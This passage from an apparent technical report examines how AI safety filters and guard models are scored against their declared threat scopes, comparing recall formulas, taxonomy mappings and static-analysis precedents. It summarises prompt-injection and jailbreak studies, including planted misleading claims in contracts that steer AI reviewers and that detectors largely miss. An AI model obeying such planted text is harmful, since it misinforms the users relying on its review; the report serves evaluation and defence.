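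Leaving a class unmatched is also a choice. Antypas and colleagues gave none of the three filters a score for drugs, but the MLCommons taxonomy puts the sale, purchase and use of dangerous substances under "non-violent crimes", which is one of Llama Guard 2's categories. Someone else could have matched the two and given Llama Guard 2 a score for drugs, perhaps a poor one, since the category also covers theft and fraud. They acknowledged that differences between taxonomies may have affected the filters' scores.

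### MLCommons' comparison of seventeen taxonomies

The largest of these mappings compares taxonomies and does not measure any filter's performance. Vidgen and colleagues took the seven hazards that the MLCommons benchmark tested and looked for counterparts in 17 other taxonomies from safety filters and research papers. The seven hazards were violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, self-harm and hate. They found substantial overlap and counted four taxonomies that covered all seven hazards and another seven that missed only one, although their published totals account for only 16 of the 17 taxonomies.

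Some of the matches are generous. The team counted Perspective's "toxicity" as a counterpart for self-harm, child sexual exploitation, non-violent crimes and sex-related crimes. Perspective therefore lacked a counterpart only for indiscriminate weapons, while OpenAI's service lacked one for three of the seven hazards. But Markov and colleagues gave Perspective no score for self-harm, and Meta's team used self-harm as its example of a category that Perspective lacked. Perspective also scored only 0.107 on self-harm prompts in Meta's results, which supports not counting "toxicity" as a match for self-harm.

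The comparison also treats similar categories differently. It counts "violence" as covering indiscriminate weapons in OpenAI's taxonomy but not in Azure's. It gives OpenAI no counterpart for child sexual exploitation, even though the paper it cites for that taxonomy lists sexual content involving minors as a subcategory. Vidgen and colleagues said that some of the matches were imperfect, but that they considered the matches reasonable based on each taxonomy's documentation. The matches may be reasonable for a broad overview, but a tester who used them to decide which misses count would get some odd results.

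Suppose a toxicity filter catches 80 of 100 hateful items and 10 of 100 self-harm items. With the same declaration and test items, the filter's own-scope recall is 80% if the mapper decides that "toxicity" doesn't include self-harm, but 45% (90 out of 200) if the mapper follows the MLCommons comparison and includes self-harm.

### Checking the mapper's choices

Someone matching threats to test labels can go further and change the labels themselves. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes a filter that judges content against written policies. Its developers checked samples from several test sets and reversed labels that contradicted their own policy, which combined definitions from MLCommons and OpenAI. This is reasonable because test sets define harm differently, and a filter should not lose marks for following its policy. But it also meant the developers could change the answers used to score their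 own filter. They documented their reasons for each test set, so outsiders can check them.

A mapper should at least publish the full mapping, with a reason for each doubtful match. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, call mapping "a documented judgment, not a measurement". They sorted datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French into six kinds of harm, but some of the original labels did not describe a topic. One dataset, for example, graded posts as derogatory, exclusionary or dangerous. They advise against inferring coverage from a label's name, and recommend keeping the original labels so that others can redo the mapping. The mapper could use MITRE's values for match accuracy to record how close each match is.

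Publishing the mapping lets readers see questionable choices, but it doesn't show whether other people would have made the same ones. To test that, a second person, preferably someone who doesn't work for any of the filters' makers, should map the same categories without seeing the first mapping. The two can then report how often they agreed and how they resolved their disagreements.

Some teams apply a similar check to individual test items, which takes more work but avoids relying on a single match for a whole label. Mo and colleagues combined nine datasets and found that mapping their labels directly introduced too many errors, so they had three language models relabel the items. The models agreed fully on 20,133 items, and human annotators settled disputed cases. The finished set has 32,460 items. *Omni-UBench* (2026), a test for filters that handle several types of media, reduced the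 work by mapping labels directly where a source's taxonomy was compatible. It relabelled the other items and corrected those with low agreement by hand.

Relabelling still leaves room for disagreement. Chua and colleagues compared the labels of three language models with the consensus of six human experts on 50 examples, all using the same six categories. Agreement was between 0.68 and 0.72, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A gap of one or two points between filters could easily disappear if different people labelled the test.

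The most direct check is to score the filters under more than one mapping. A strict mapping could count only exact matches, and a generous one could also count partial matches. If the filters rank the same under both, the mapper's choices matter little for that comparison.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* reports a related test of Llama Guard 4, run once with the filter's own list of categories and once with the benchmark's. The score is the chance that the filter rates a random harmful item above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On attacks that split a harmful task into smaller steps, the score rose from 0.913 to 0.928 with the benchmark's list. On prompt injections it barely changed, from 0.803 to 0.802. Qwen3Guard scored 0.897 and 0.634 on the same two tests, so Llama Guard 4 scored higher with either list, but its lead on the split-up tasks nearly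 doubled with the benchmark's list, from 0.016 to 0.031.

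## Three ways to compute the score

After matching a filter's declaration to the labels in a test set, a tester can calculate the filter's recall on each threat class. To combine those figures into a single score, the tester has to decide which classes to count and how to weight them, and either decision can change which filter ranks first.

### The formulas

Let C be the set of threat classes in the test, Dᵢ the set of classes that the maker of filter i declares it covers, and rᵢ(c) the filter's recall on class c. Bars around a set mean the number of classes in it.

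The full-set score averages recall over every class in the test:

Fullᵢ = (1 / |C|) × Σ rᵢ(c), for all c in C

The own-scope score averages it over the classes that the filter's own maker declares:

Ownᵢ = (1 / |Dᵢ|) × Σ rᵢ(c), for all c in Dᵢ

The common-scope score uses the set K of classes that all n filters declare, K = D₁ ∩ D₂ ∩ … ∩ Dₙ:

Commonᵢ = (1 / |K|) × Σ rᵢ(c), for all c in K

If a test has no items for a class a maker declares, the tester has to leave that class out of Dᵢ and should list it as untested. If K is empty, the filters have no common-scope score.

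These formulas give every class the same weight, however many items it has. The alternative is to pool the items, which means adding up all the harmful items in the counted classes and finding the share that the filter flagged. If class c has h(c) harmful items, the pooled score is

Σ h(c) × rᵢ(c) / Σ h(c)

Averaging and pooling give the same result when all the classes are the same size.

### Two filters and three results

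Suppose a test has 100 harmful items in each of five classes. Filter A's maker declares all five, and Filter B's maker declares only hate and sexual content.

| Recall | Hate | Sexual | Self-harm | Weapons | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 96% | 96% | 80% | 70% | 58% |
| Filter B | 95% | 95% | 30% (not declared) | 10% (not declared) | 5% (not declared) |

The three scores are:

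| Score | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Full-set | 80% | 47% |
| Own-scope | 80% | 95% |
| Common-scope | 96% | 95% |

The full-set score is the most useful for an operator who plans to run one filter and expects all five threats equally often. In that setting, Filter B would let through more than half of the harmful items. If some threats are more common than others, the operator can weight the classes by expected traffic.

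The own-scope score measures how well a filter does the job its maker describes. Filter B does that job well, but its 15-point lead does not make it the better filter, because Filter A has higher recall in all five classes. Filter A's average is lower only because it includes three classes that are harder for both filters. Filter A's maker could raise its score to 96% by no longer claiming to cover those three classes.

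The common-scope score suits a buyer who needs to filter hate and sexual content and wants to know which of the two filters does it better. MITRE designed its format for coverage claims with this kind of comparison in mind. The two filters are about equal here. Filter A caught two more items out of 200, which could easily be due to chance.

The full-set score is a weighted average of the own-scope score and the average recall on undeclared classes, each weighted by its share of the classes. For Filter B, this is 2/5 × 95% + 3/5 × 15% = 38% + 9% = 47%, so 9 of its 47 points come from classes its maker does not declare.

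### Averaging or pooling

Class sizes affect the pooled score when they differ. If the test had 500 hate items instead of 100, Filter A's pooled full-set score would rise from 80% to 87% and Filter B's from 47% to 68%. Filter B gains more because the extra items are all in a class it covers.

Harsh and colleagues tested 14 guard models on every item, so their comparison uses a pooled full-set score. Self-harm contributed 173 of the 43,393 harmful items. A filter that missed all of them would lose only 0.4 percentage points of pooled recall, but it would lose 12.5 points if each of the eight classes had equal weight.

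Averaging the published results across classes changes the scores. Llama Guard's recall rises from 33% to 42% because it did best on violence and self-harm, which have few items. EthicalEye, a toxicity detector, beats Intel's PoliteGuard 60% to 59% when the items are pooled, but falls behind, 54% to 56%, when the classes are averaged. EthicalEye caught 90% of the harassment, the largest class, but only 19% of the violence.

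An own-scope score can be lower than a full-set score. In the same results, ShieldGemma averages 52% over all eight classes but 49% over the three that match harms on Google's list by name (hate speech, sexual content and harassment), because it did badly on harassment. If the tester also counts self-harm as part of Google's "dangerous content", the own-scope average rises to 60%.

### A common-scope study of software tools

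The clearest example of a common-scope score comes from software security. *On the capability of static code analysis to detect security vulnerabilities* (Goseva-Popstojanova and Perhinschi, 2015) compared three commercial tools that scan source code for flaws. The researchers used the tools' documentation to find the weakness types that all three were designed to detect, and found 22 for C and C++ and 19 for Java.

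They then ran the tools on Juliet, a collection of small test programs written by the US National Security Agency (NSA). Each test case has one flawed function and at least one similar function without the flaw. A tool got credit for a flaw if it reported the right CWE entry or an entry directly above or below it in the CWE hierarchy.

All three tools completely missed six of the 22 C and C++ types, even though their documentation claimed coverage of them. These failures therefore still count when unclaimed types are excluded. The six types make up 27% of a score averaged over types, but only 4.5% of a pooled score, because they contain 966 of the 21,265 flawed functions.

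For Java, pooling changed the order of the tools:

| Java recall | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over 19 types | 49% | 35% | 36% |
| Pooled over 7,516 flawed functions | 14% | 26% | 3% |

Tool A had the best average, and Tool B had the best pooled score. Three types (integer overflow, array index errors and HTTP response splitting) contain 88% of the flawed functions, so they largely determine the pooled score. For each of the two largest types, only one of the three tools found any flaws. Seven other types have only 19 flawed functions between them, and four of those types have one each. A tool that found that one function scored 100% for the type, which counted as much in the average as finding all 2,622 integer overflows.

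Goseva-Popstojanova and Perhinschi also ranked the tools within each weakness type, leaving out types with fewer than ten test cases, and tested whether the average ranks differed by more than chance would explain. They found no significant difference in recall for either language. But only 12 Java types remained, and a test that small can miss real differences, so the result doesn't show that the tools were equally good.

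They also tried the tools on three real open-source programs with 44 known vulnerabilities. Ten of these did not match any CWE entry. A tester can't compute an own-scope or common-scope score for vulnerabilities like these, because nobody can tell whether a tool's declaration includes them.

### Own-scope scores and measured coverage

Diaz and Bermejo used an own-scope score in an earlier study of nine tools. According to Goseva-Popstojanova and Perhinschi, Diaz and Bermejo tested the tools on 78 small C programs covering 21 weakness types and left out the vulnerabilities that a given tool was not designed to detect. Recall ranged from 53% to 77%. They applied the rule explicitly, unlike most comparisons of AI filters. Markov and colleagues, for example, did something similar by leaving Perspective's table cell for self-harm blank.

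The West Virginia researchers treated those figures as equivalent to their own pooled recall for C and C++, which ranged from 25% to 59%. They attributed the gap to the small size of the earlier test. The formula is the same, but each of the nine tools could have been scored on a different set of test programs. The scores of 53% to 77% therefore show how well each tool did on its own claims, and they don't rank the tools on equal terms.

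The NSA's *Sticking to the Facts* (2011) comes close to own-scope scoring but is not a clear case of it. The agency ran nine tools in their default settings on 59,125 test cases. It grouped the cases into 13 weakness classes and calculated results for each class, but did not try to name a best tool. The average tool covered 8 of the 13 classes and found 22% of the flaws in the classes it covered.

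This keeps unclaimed or unsupported classes from lowering the 22% figure, while the "8 of 13" shows how much each tool left out. But the presentation doesn't define "covered". It could mean that the vendor claimed the class, or that the tool found at least one flaw in it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defined a tool's coverage by its results. *Evaluating Bug Finders* (Delaitre, Stivalet and colleagues, 2015) describes a NIST exercise with 14 tools, whose makers ran them and sent in the output. A tool covered a weakness type if it correctly reported at least one example, so a tool that found examples of two types in a group of five had 40% coverage of that group.

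Delaitre and colleagues defined recall as the number of correct findings divided by all the defects in the code, including types the tool did not support, which makes it a pooled full-set score. They reported coverage separately and looked in detail at four tools on a set of artificial Java programs. Tool A had the highest recall and the broadest coverage, but it missed problems with managing passwords and other credentials that two of the others found. A buyer who mainly cared about credentials might do better with one of those two.

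An own-scope score needs to use declared coverage rather than measured coverage. If a tool's scope includes only the types where it found something, any type it claimed to cover but missed completely drops out of the calculation. In the West Virginia study, this would remove the six C and C++ types and raise all three tools' average recall. A single lucky find would also be enough to bring a type into scope.

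### Rankings that go in a circle

When filters have different declared scopes, a tester might compare them two at a time, using whatever classes each pair shares. This can produce a circle. Suppose three filters each cover two of three classes:

| Recall | Hate | Self-harm | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter X | 80% | 90% | Not declared |
| Filter Y | Not declared | 80% | 90% |
| Filter Z | 90% | Not declared | 80% |

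X beats Y on self-harm, the only class they share. Y beats Z on weapons, and Z beats X on hate. No filter is best, and a website that published only two of the three comparisons could make any filter look best. The own-scope scores are all 85%, so they don't rank the filters either.

The circle appears because each comparison uses a different class. It can't happen when every filter gets one score over the same classes, whether those are the full set or a common scope for the whole group. But X, Y and Z have no class that all three declare, so they can't be scored on a common scope. Without counting undeclared classes, a tester can only publish the table and let buyers look up the class they need.

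### F1 changes with the scope

Recall on a class stays the same whatever other classes the tester counts. F1 does not, because it combines harmful and harmless items. If r is a filter's recall, f its false-alarm rate, H the number of harmful items and N the number of harmless ones, then

F1 = 2r / (1 + r + f × N/H)

A narrower scope usually reduces H. If the harmless items stay the same, N/H rises and F1 falls. Suppose two filters both catch 90% of the harmful items in their scope and flag 5% of the same 500 harmless items. One declares five classes of 100 items each, and the other declares two.

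| | Five classes | Two classes |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful items in scope | 500 | 200 |
| Caught | 450 | 180 |
| Missed | 50 | 20 |
| False alarms | 25 | 25 |
| F1 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

The narrow filter gets a lower F1 even though its recall and false-alarm rate are the same. An own-scope F1 therefore still partly penalises specialising, which own-scope scoring is meant to avoid. Juliet largely avoids this problem because each harmless function belongs to a particular flaw, so a tester who drops a weakness type also drops its harmless functions. In a filter test with one shared pool of harmless prompts, dropping a threat type leaves all the harmless prompts in the score.

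Results from Harsh and colleagues show how much F1 can change. When they raised the toxicity cut-off for counting a text as harmful from 0.3 to 0.7, the share of harmful items in the test fell from 91% to 24%. Qwen3Guard's outputs did not change, but its F1 fell from 0.82 to 0.49 and its F1 rank from first to tenth. It ranked first by recall at every cut-off they tried. Not all of the drop in F1 comes from the lower share of harmful items, because raising the cut-off also turned thousands of borderline texts from hits into false alarms.

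Reporting recall and the false-alarm rate separately avoids the problem. A tester who needs a single number can use the G-score, which Goseva-Popstojanova and Perhinschi calculated for their tools. It is the harmonic mean of recall and the share of harmless items that a tool correctly leaves alone:

G = 2r(1 − f) / (r + 1 − f)

Both filters in the table have a G-score of 0.92, because the formula does not include the number of items.

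The NSA had a related worry about precision and F1, because its test cases had so few harmless functions that a tool could get an F1 of 0.67 by flagging everything. The agency therefore added a "discrimination rate", the share of test cases in which the tool flags the flawed function and none of the harmless ones, so a tool that flags everything would score zero. Testers of safety filters could do the same by pairing each harmful prompt with a similarly worded harmless one.

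### The cost of a common scope

Adding filters to a comparison can only shrink the common scope or leave it unchanged. Adding a hate speech detector to Filters A and B would reduce the common scope from two classes to one, and then adding a prompt-injection detector would leave no classes in common.

The 14 models that Harsh and colleagues tested have no common scope, because MetaHateBERT detects only hate speech and PoliteGuard only sorts text by how polite it is. Without those two models, ShieldGemma would still limit the comparison to at most the four harms on Google's list.

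Adding a filter to the comparison can also reverse the order of the existing ones. Suppose Filter B had caught 97% of hate and 93% of sexual content, which still averages 95%. Filter A would lead 96% to 95% on the average of the two classes. If the hate speech detector were then added, only hate would count, and Filter B would lead 97% to 96%.

Smaller scopes also have fewer test items, so chance affects the result more. The common-scope score leaves out a broad filter's results on its other classes, good or bad. Filter A's 58% recall on prompt injection doesn't affect its common-scope score, although it would matter to an operator who relied on the filter to stop those attacks.

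Testers can keep the common scope from shrinking by leaving out narrow products. Goseva-Popstojanova and Perhinschi started with a list of 22 tools and preferred those that supported many weakness types. They rejected FindBugs, a free tool with a good reputation for finding bugs in Java code, because it covered only five of their Java types. Including it would have cut the Java comparison from 19 types to five.

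Even without FindBugs, the tools' common scope was a small part of the weaknesses they might encounter. The NSA's 2010 test cases covered 116 weakness types for C and C++ and 106 for Java, about five times as many as the West Virginia study could use. Leaving out FindBugs kept more types in the test, but the study then could not show whether this specialist tool was better than the commercial tools on the five types it covered. A separate comparison on those five types would have answered that without shrinking the main one.

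## What filters do outside their declared scope

Filter B's own-scope score would be 95% whether it caught every weapons request in the test or none. An operator who runs it alone needs to know how many it catches. In studies of real filters, some miss nearly all threats outside the scope their makers claim, while others catch a useful share.

### Four guard models on the same items

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared four guard models with six general-purpose language models. Hu took about 200 items, roughly half of them harmful, from each of seven public safety benchmarks and recorded whether each model flagged them. The table gives averages over six of the seven benchmarks.

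| | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Aegis | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| Average of the general models | 32.9% | 18.2% |

All four guards had lower false-alarm rates than the average general model. Llama 3.1 8B raises that average by flagging about 82% of the harmless items. Without it, the average falls to about 23%, which is still higher than any guard's rate. OLMo 2, a general model, had a rate of about 11%, lower than WildGuard's or Aegis's.

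ShieldGemma missed most of the harmful items from BeaverTails, a benchmark with 14 harm categories. Hu connects these misses to ShieldGemma's policy, which covers only four harm types. This explanation is plausible, but Hu does not separate misses inside each guard's declared scope from misses outside it. Some of ShieldGemma's misses are probably failures on harms it claims to cover, since it also caught little of the harassment in the study by Harsh and colleagues, and its policy covers harassment. OLMo 2 missed 94% of the harmful BeaverTails items, and it has no list of covered harms that could explain this. Hu released every model's decision on every item, so another researcher could match the BeaverTails categories to ShieldGemma's four harm types and count the misses inside and outside its scope.

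The missing seventh benchmark is Ethics, which contains descriptions of actions that people have labelled moral or immoral. Hu left it out of the guard comparison because content-safety guards are not meant to make such moral judgements. For example, breaking a promise can be immoral, but a description of it is not necessarily harmful content.

Leaving out Ethics was a decision about scope, and Hu made it rather than the guards' makers. It could have had a large effect. If neither guard had flagged anything in Ethics, the average miss rate over all seven benchmarks would have been about 57% for ShieldGemma and about 44% for Llama Guard 3. Within BeaverTails, however, Hu counts ShieldGemma's misses even for harms that Google never listed. A rule of dropping only the classes that none of the compared guards cover would justify both choices, but Hu does not state one.

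WildGuard and Aegis were trained on data that overlaps with the benchmarks of the same names, which may partly explain their low miss rates. All the items are in English, and the test does not cover longer conversations.

### Attack detectors and plain requests

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) deliberately tested filters on threats their makers did not claim to cover. Their benchmark, BELLS, has about 30 direct harmful requests in each of 11 categories and more than 4,000 harmful requests disguised with jailbreaks.

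LLM Guard, an open-source filter from Protect AI, caught about 80% of the disguised requests. It caught none of the direct requests in nine categories and about one in each of the other two. Meta's Prompt Guard caught about 55% of the disguised requests, but it caught none of the direct requests in six categories and no more than 20% in any of the others. A plain question about how to build a bomb doesn't attack the model's instructions, so it gives a detector of such attacks little to detect.

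Mariaccia and colleagues explained that filters in real use face a broad range of threats, and that testing them outside their "advertised niche" would encourage makers to clarify what they cover. The next version of the benchmark, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), instead tested each specialised filter only on its main use, so four of the five dedicated attack detectors have no content moderation scores. The fifth, Lakera Guard, was tested on both attack detection and content moderation because its maker built it for both. Limiting the tests in this way is fairer to specialised filters, but the newer results alone don't show how little an attack detector may do against plain harmful requests.

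In the newer benchmark, scope affects false alarms as well as misses. Waibl and colleagues counted a harmless request inside a jailbreak as harmless, because they wanted to measure whether filters recognised harmful intent. Every dedicated jailbreak detector had an average false-alarm rate above 25% on such items, and Lakera Guard's was 82%. If a maker says its detector looks for jailbreaks whatever the topic, some of those flags are correct by the maker's definition. A test that scores each filter on its declared scope therefore also has to use that scope to decide which items count as harmless.

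In *BELLS-O*, Waibl and colleagues prompted general models to look for harm, then scored them on prompt injections, which may contain nothing harmful apart from the attempt to redirect the target model. The best general model caught 69% of the injections, while PIGuard, a dedicated detector, caught 92%. Waibl and colleagues acknowledge that prompting the models to look for injections might have narrowed the gap.

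### Content filters on agent tasks

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, tested Llama Guard 3 on two sets of items about agents. The first had 60 tool calls, including violations such as emailing personal data to someone not on an approved list. Llama Guard 3 flagged 85% of the violations and 9% of the permitted calls. The second set came from AgentDojo, a public test of attacks on agents, and the filter flagged 54% of the attackers' instructions and 10% of ordinary user tasks.

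Neither set is a clean test of the filter's declared scope. Llama Guard 3's categories include privacy and code interpreter abuse, but none covers agents that break their users' rules in general. The 85% figure therefore suggests that the filter can catch some violations its maker did not list, but the 54% figure suggests that it does so unreliably. Ray concludes that a taxonomy of harmful content carries over only partly to rules for agents.

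The AgentDojo result is also imprecise because the set had only 35 attacker instructions. The filter caught 19 of them, so its recall on similar instructions could plausibly be from 38% to 70%.

The filter may also have lacked information it needed. Ray gave it the instructions without the events that led up to them, and some requests are wrong only because an attacker made them. In a separate test, Ray showed general models pairs of identical tool calls and changed only whether the user or an untrusted tool response asked for the action. The largest model gave the unauthorised version a higher risk score in 116 of 123 pairs. A filter that saw only the call could not have told the two versions apart, whatever threats its maker said it covered. Some misses that seem to come from a filter's categories may therefore come from the tester's choice of input.

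*StepGuard* (2026) reports similar difficulties for content filters on agent-safety benchmarks, particularly when the filters must follow tool use over several steps. Specialising in agents did not always help. One agent guard, AgentDoG, was better than its base model at judging whole sequences of actions but worse at judging individual steps. "Agent safety" is therefore too broad to be a single threat class in a declaration.

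Changing the rules can have a similar effect. *LPG* (2026) found that ShieldGemma's performance fell sharply on a test of whether web agents had broken written policies.

### False claims in contracts

Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, studied a threat that prompt-injection detectors almost completely missed. Companies use language models to review contracts written by the other party, who could add a sentence to mislead the model. Heimann and colleagues wrote nine misleading instructions, such as an order to record that the contract contains no service guarantees, and three claims that the matter was already settled. One was that lawyers for both sides had reviewed the relevant terms and confirmed that the contract contains no service guarantees. This claim contains no order, but a model that believes it might not check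 the terms.

Some of the 11 detectors the team tested give high scores to almost any short text. The others scored the three claims at 0.009 or less on their own, far below the default threshold of 0.5. Two of the high-scoring detectors, deepset and DistilBERT, flagged all three claims, but they also flagged all 60 unaltered contracts in this test. The first version of Prompt Guard flagged one claim on its own, but when the team put that claim into contracts, it flagged the claim only 2% of the time, the same rate as for harmless insertions.

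Heimann and colleagues called the claims out of scope for these detectors because the claims contain no instructions. This exclusion fits Meta's definition of prompt injection, but the difference between in-scope and out-of-scope text can be small. One in-scope item tells reviewers to leave the service terms out of their results. Its out-of-scope counterpart states that those terms are in a separate letter and excluded from review. Either could lead a model to report that it found no service terms, leaving the user equally misinformed.

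The team asked two general models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, whether each excerpt contained text planted to manipulate an automated reader. Both caught some of the claims, and Haiku, the cheaper model, caught more. The question gave them a broader scope than the detectors had, so the comparison is unfair as a ranking of detection skill but useful to a law firm deciding what to install.

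The detectors would still perform poorly if the three claims were left out. With false alarms limited to 1%, the best one caught 32% of the in-scope instructions in a public collection of contracts and 38% in the team's private collection. Declared scope can explain why the detectors missed the claims, but they also missed most of the instructions that fell within it.

The results on planted claims come from only three templates, in English-language commercial contracts from the United States. The researchers planted the text themselves because they knew of few real attacks. When they repeated the test with claims about confidentiality instead of service guarantees, no detector did much better than chance.

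### Protection that a declaration leaves out

A defence can also stop threats that its maker never claimed to cover. Maiorano tested this in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026), using five threat categories from the OWASP Top 10 for language model applications, a community-maintained list of security risks. Maiorano built four small test applications and ran a scanner with 17 attack probes against each. The table shows how many findings the scanner reported; one probe can produce several.

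| Threat | No defences | Refusal filter only | Budget controls only | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Agents with too much power | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Leaks of the system prompt | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive use of resources | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The budget controls were meant to prevent excessive use. They limited response length, allowed only one model and accepted no more than five requests per second. In this test, they also eliminated the findings for sensitive information, jailbreaks and system prompt leaks.

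The extra protection came from the limit on requests. The scanner sent its probes quickly, and the application rejected many of them before they could succeed. When Maiorano sent 60 attacks and 300 rewordings slowly enough to stay under the limit, the budget controls blocked none of them. Maiorano also warns that an operator who later raised the limit for heavy users could bring back the information leak without realising it.

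The experiment is weak evidence about AI filters, because budget controls do not classify content and the four applications were simple programs that repeated prompts back instead of running a language model. But it does show why a tester should find out how a defence stopped an undeclared threat before giving the defence credit.

Filters can provide extra protection more dependably when their categories overlap. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) describes a filter with a separate score for each of 14 categories. It caught 78.6% of harmful requests when any score could trigger a flag, and 75.3% when only the score for the request's own category counted. Other categories caught about 13% of the requests that the request's own category missed. The biggest differences were in sexual content and illegal activities, which overlap with sex crimes and fraud.

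Models can also put a harm into the wrong category and still flag it. *ProGuard* (2025) removed half the categories from several taxonomies and tested whether models could tell that some harmful content no longer fitted. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini tended to force it into one of the remaining categories. A filter that did this might still block the content. Meta instead trained the original Llama Guard to answer "safe" when the relevant category was missing from its prompt. Two filters with the same declared scope could therefore behave very differently outside it.

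### Two ways to read a miss

Meta does not claim that Prompt Guard blocks plain requests for bomb-making instructions, so counting these misses in the filter's main score would penalise it for being specialised.

Disclosing a gap in a filter's coverage doesn't protect an operator who has no other filter. If the filter misses a bomb request, the request reaches the model whether or not the maker disclosed the gap. Nor does disclosure help a law firm whose detector misses a false claim in a contract. Ray argues that operators should judge a filter by how well it separates the violations they care about from permitted actions, and that they can't learn this from a product being called a "guardrail."

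Scoring a filter only on the threats it claims to cover helps a buyer check the maker's claims, but the score can badly mislead an operator who needs to know whether that filter is enough on its own.

### Testing undeclared classes separately

Testers should therefore run every filter on all the threat classes in the test, and publish the results for undeclared classes next to the own-scope score without adding them to it. Suppose a new Filter C declares the same two classes as Filter B and does equally well on them:

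| Recall | Own-scope score | Self-harm (undeclared) | Weapons (undeclared) | Prompt injection (undeclared) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter B | 95% | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| Filter C | 95% | 75% | 60% | 5% |

If false alarms and price are similar, an operator who can run only one filter should choose Filter C, though the own-scope scores alone give no reason to prefer it. The last column also shows that neither filter offers much protection against prompt injection.

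The operator should still treat Filter C's 75% on self-harm with more caution than a declared result. The filter's maker has not said it will maintain that performance, and an update could remove it without making any of the maker's claims false. Anyone who relies on undeclared protection needs to retest it after each update.

Testers should not count it as a false alarm when a filter flags a harmful item from an undeclared class. Otherwise Filter C would score worse for blocking weapons requests. Testers should also check that each item contains enough information for a filter to recognise the threat, for example by running a capable general model on the same input. If a filter cannot accept the input at all, as when Harbour would need to read a tool response, the table should show "cannot run" instead of 0%. The operator then knows that this threat needs a different kind of filter and that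 lowering Harbour's threshold would not help.

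## How a declared scope can be chosen to flatter

A maker who knows that undeclared classes will not count towards the own-scope score has a reason to declare fewer of them.

### What a maker gains by withdrawing a claim

Suppose a filter has an average recall of m over the k classes its maker declares. If the maker declares one more class, on which the filter's recall is r, the new average is (km + r) / (k + 1). Subtracting m gives the change:

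Change from adding a class = (r − m) / (k + 1)

If a filter's average recall over its k declared classes is m, adding a class with recall r lowers the average whenever r is below m. Removing a declared class with recall r changes the average by (m − r) / (k − 1), so a developer can raise the average by dropping any class that falls below it.

Filter A, from the earlier example, had an own-scope score of 80% over five classes. Its maker could raise that score in three steps:

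| Claim withdrawn | Classes left | Own-scope score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 80% |
| Prompt injection (recall 58%) | 4 | 85.5% |
| Weapons (recall 70%) | 3 | 90.7% |
| Self-harm (recall 80%) | 2 | 96% |

The filter is the same in every row. Dropping self-harm first would not have raised the average, because the filter's recall on self-harm was equal to it. Dropping prompt injection raised the average to 85.5%, so dropping self-harm would then raise it further. A maker who is free to choose the scope can keep dropping below-average classes until all the remaining ones have the same recall, so any filter can score as well as it does on its best class.

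The gains can be large for real filters too. In Harsh and colleagues' results, ShieldGemma averaged 49% over hate speech, sexual content and harassment. If harassment were left out of the declared scope, it would average about 65%.

With a pooled score, the gain from dropping a weak class also depends on the size of the class. If the declared classes contain H harmful items and the filter catches a share P of them, dropping a class with h items and recall r adds h(P − r) / (H − h) to the score. A weak class with 500 items is therefore much more tempting to drop than an equally weak one with 20.

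The same arithmetic can discourage a maker from declaring real improvements. Filter B caught 30% of self-harm content, which its maker did not claim to cover. If the maker raised that to 90% and declared the class, Filter B's own-scope score would fall from 95% to 93.3%. The maker might therefore leave the class undeclared, and customers couldn't rely on the better protection they were getting.

Many customers want a filter that covers a long list of threats, which can partly offset the incentive to declare a narrow scope. But this works only if customers see the list as well as the score.

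For AI filters, the risk of selective declaration is inferred from this incentive and from precedents in other kinds of security testing. Comparisons of AI filters mostly haven't stated how they chose their scope, so makers have had little reason to narrow a declaration to improve a score. The table in the AprielGuard paper, where only AprielGuard had a tick in every row, shows that a maker can choose flattering terms for a comparison, but it doesn't show a maker withdrawing a claim to avoid a bad result. Vendors of other security products have had much more at stake, because certificates and test results help them win contracts.

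### Drawing the boundary too narrowly

A maker can also claim to cover the same threat but define it more narrowly. Suppose 60 of the 100 weapons items in Filter A's test are about firearms and explosives, and the filter catches 57 of them. It catches 13 of the 40 items about other weapons, so its recall on the whole class is 70%. If the maker defines "weapons" as firearms and explosives, recall rises to 95%, and the maker can still label the column "weapons" in the results table.

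Some narrow definitions are justified. Anthropic's weapons classifiers, for example, were not meant to block single facts that are easy to find. But readers can't tell from a definition's wording whether the maker excluded something because it was harmless or because the filter kept missing it.

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and operating systems, has a similar problem. The vendor writes a Security Target, a document that defines which part of the product will be evaluated and which security functions it is supposed to have. An accredited laboratory tests the product only against that document, and a national body reviews the laboratory's work. More than thirty countries recognise the certificates, and the United States relies on them when it buys products for national security systems.

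*SoK: Failure Modes in Common Criteria Product Evaluation* (Patel, 2026) is based on public records and Patel's experience as an evaluator in an American laboratory. If the vendor draws the evaluation's boundary too narrowly, the certificate "quietly excludes the parts customers actually rely on". A product can then be certified without anyone examining its most-used features, and buyers rarely check.

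A vendor can also assign a security function to something outside the product. If the Security Target states that a company's user directory handles authentication, the evaluators assume this and do not test it. Each assumption may be reasonable, but enough of them leave little to evaluate. The maker of an AI filter could do the same by assuming that another component checks tool responses, or that the operator translates every prompt into English.

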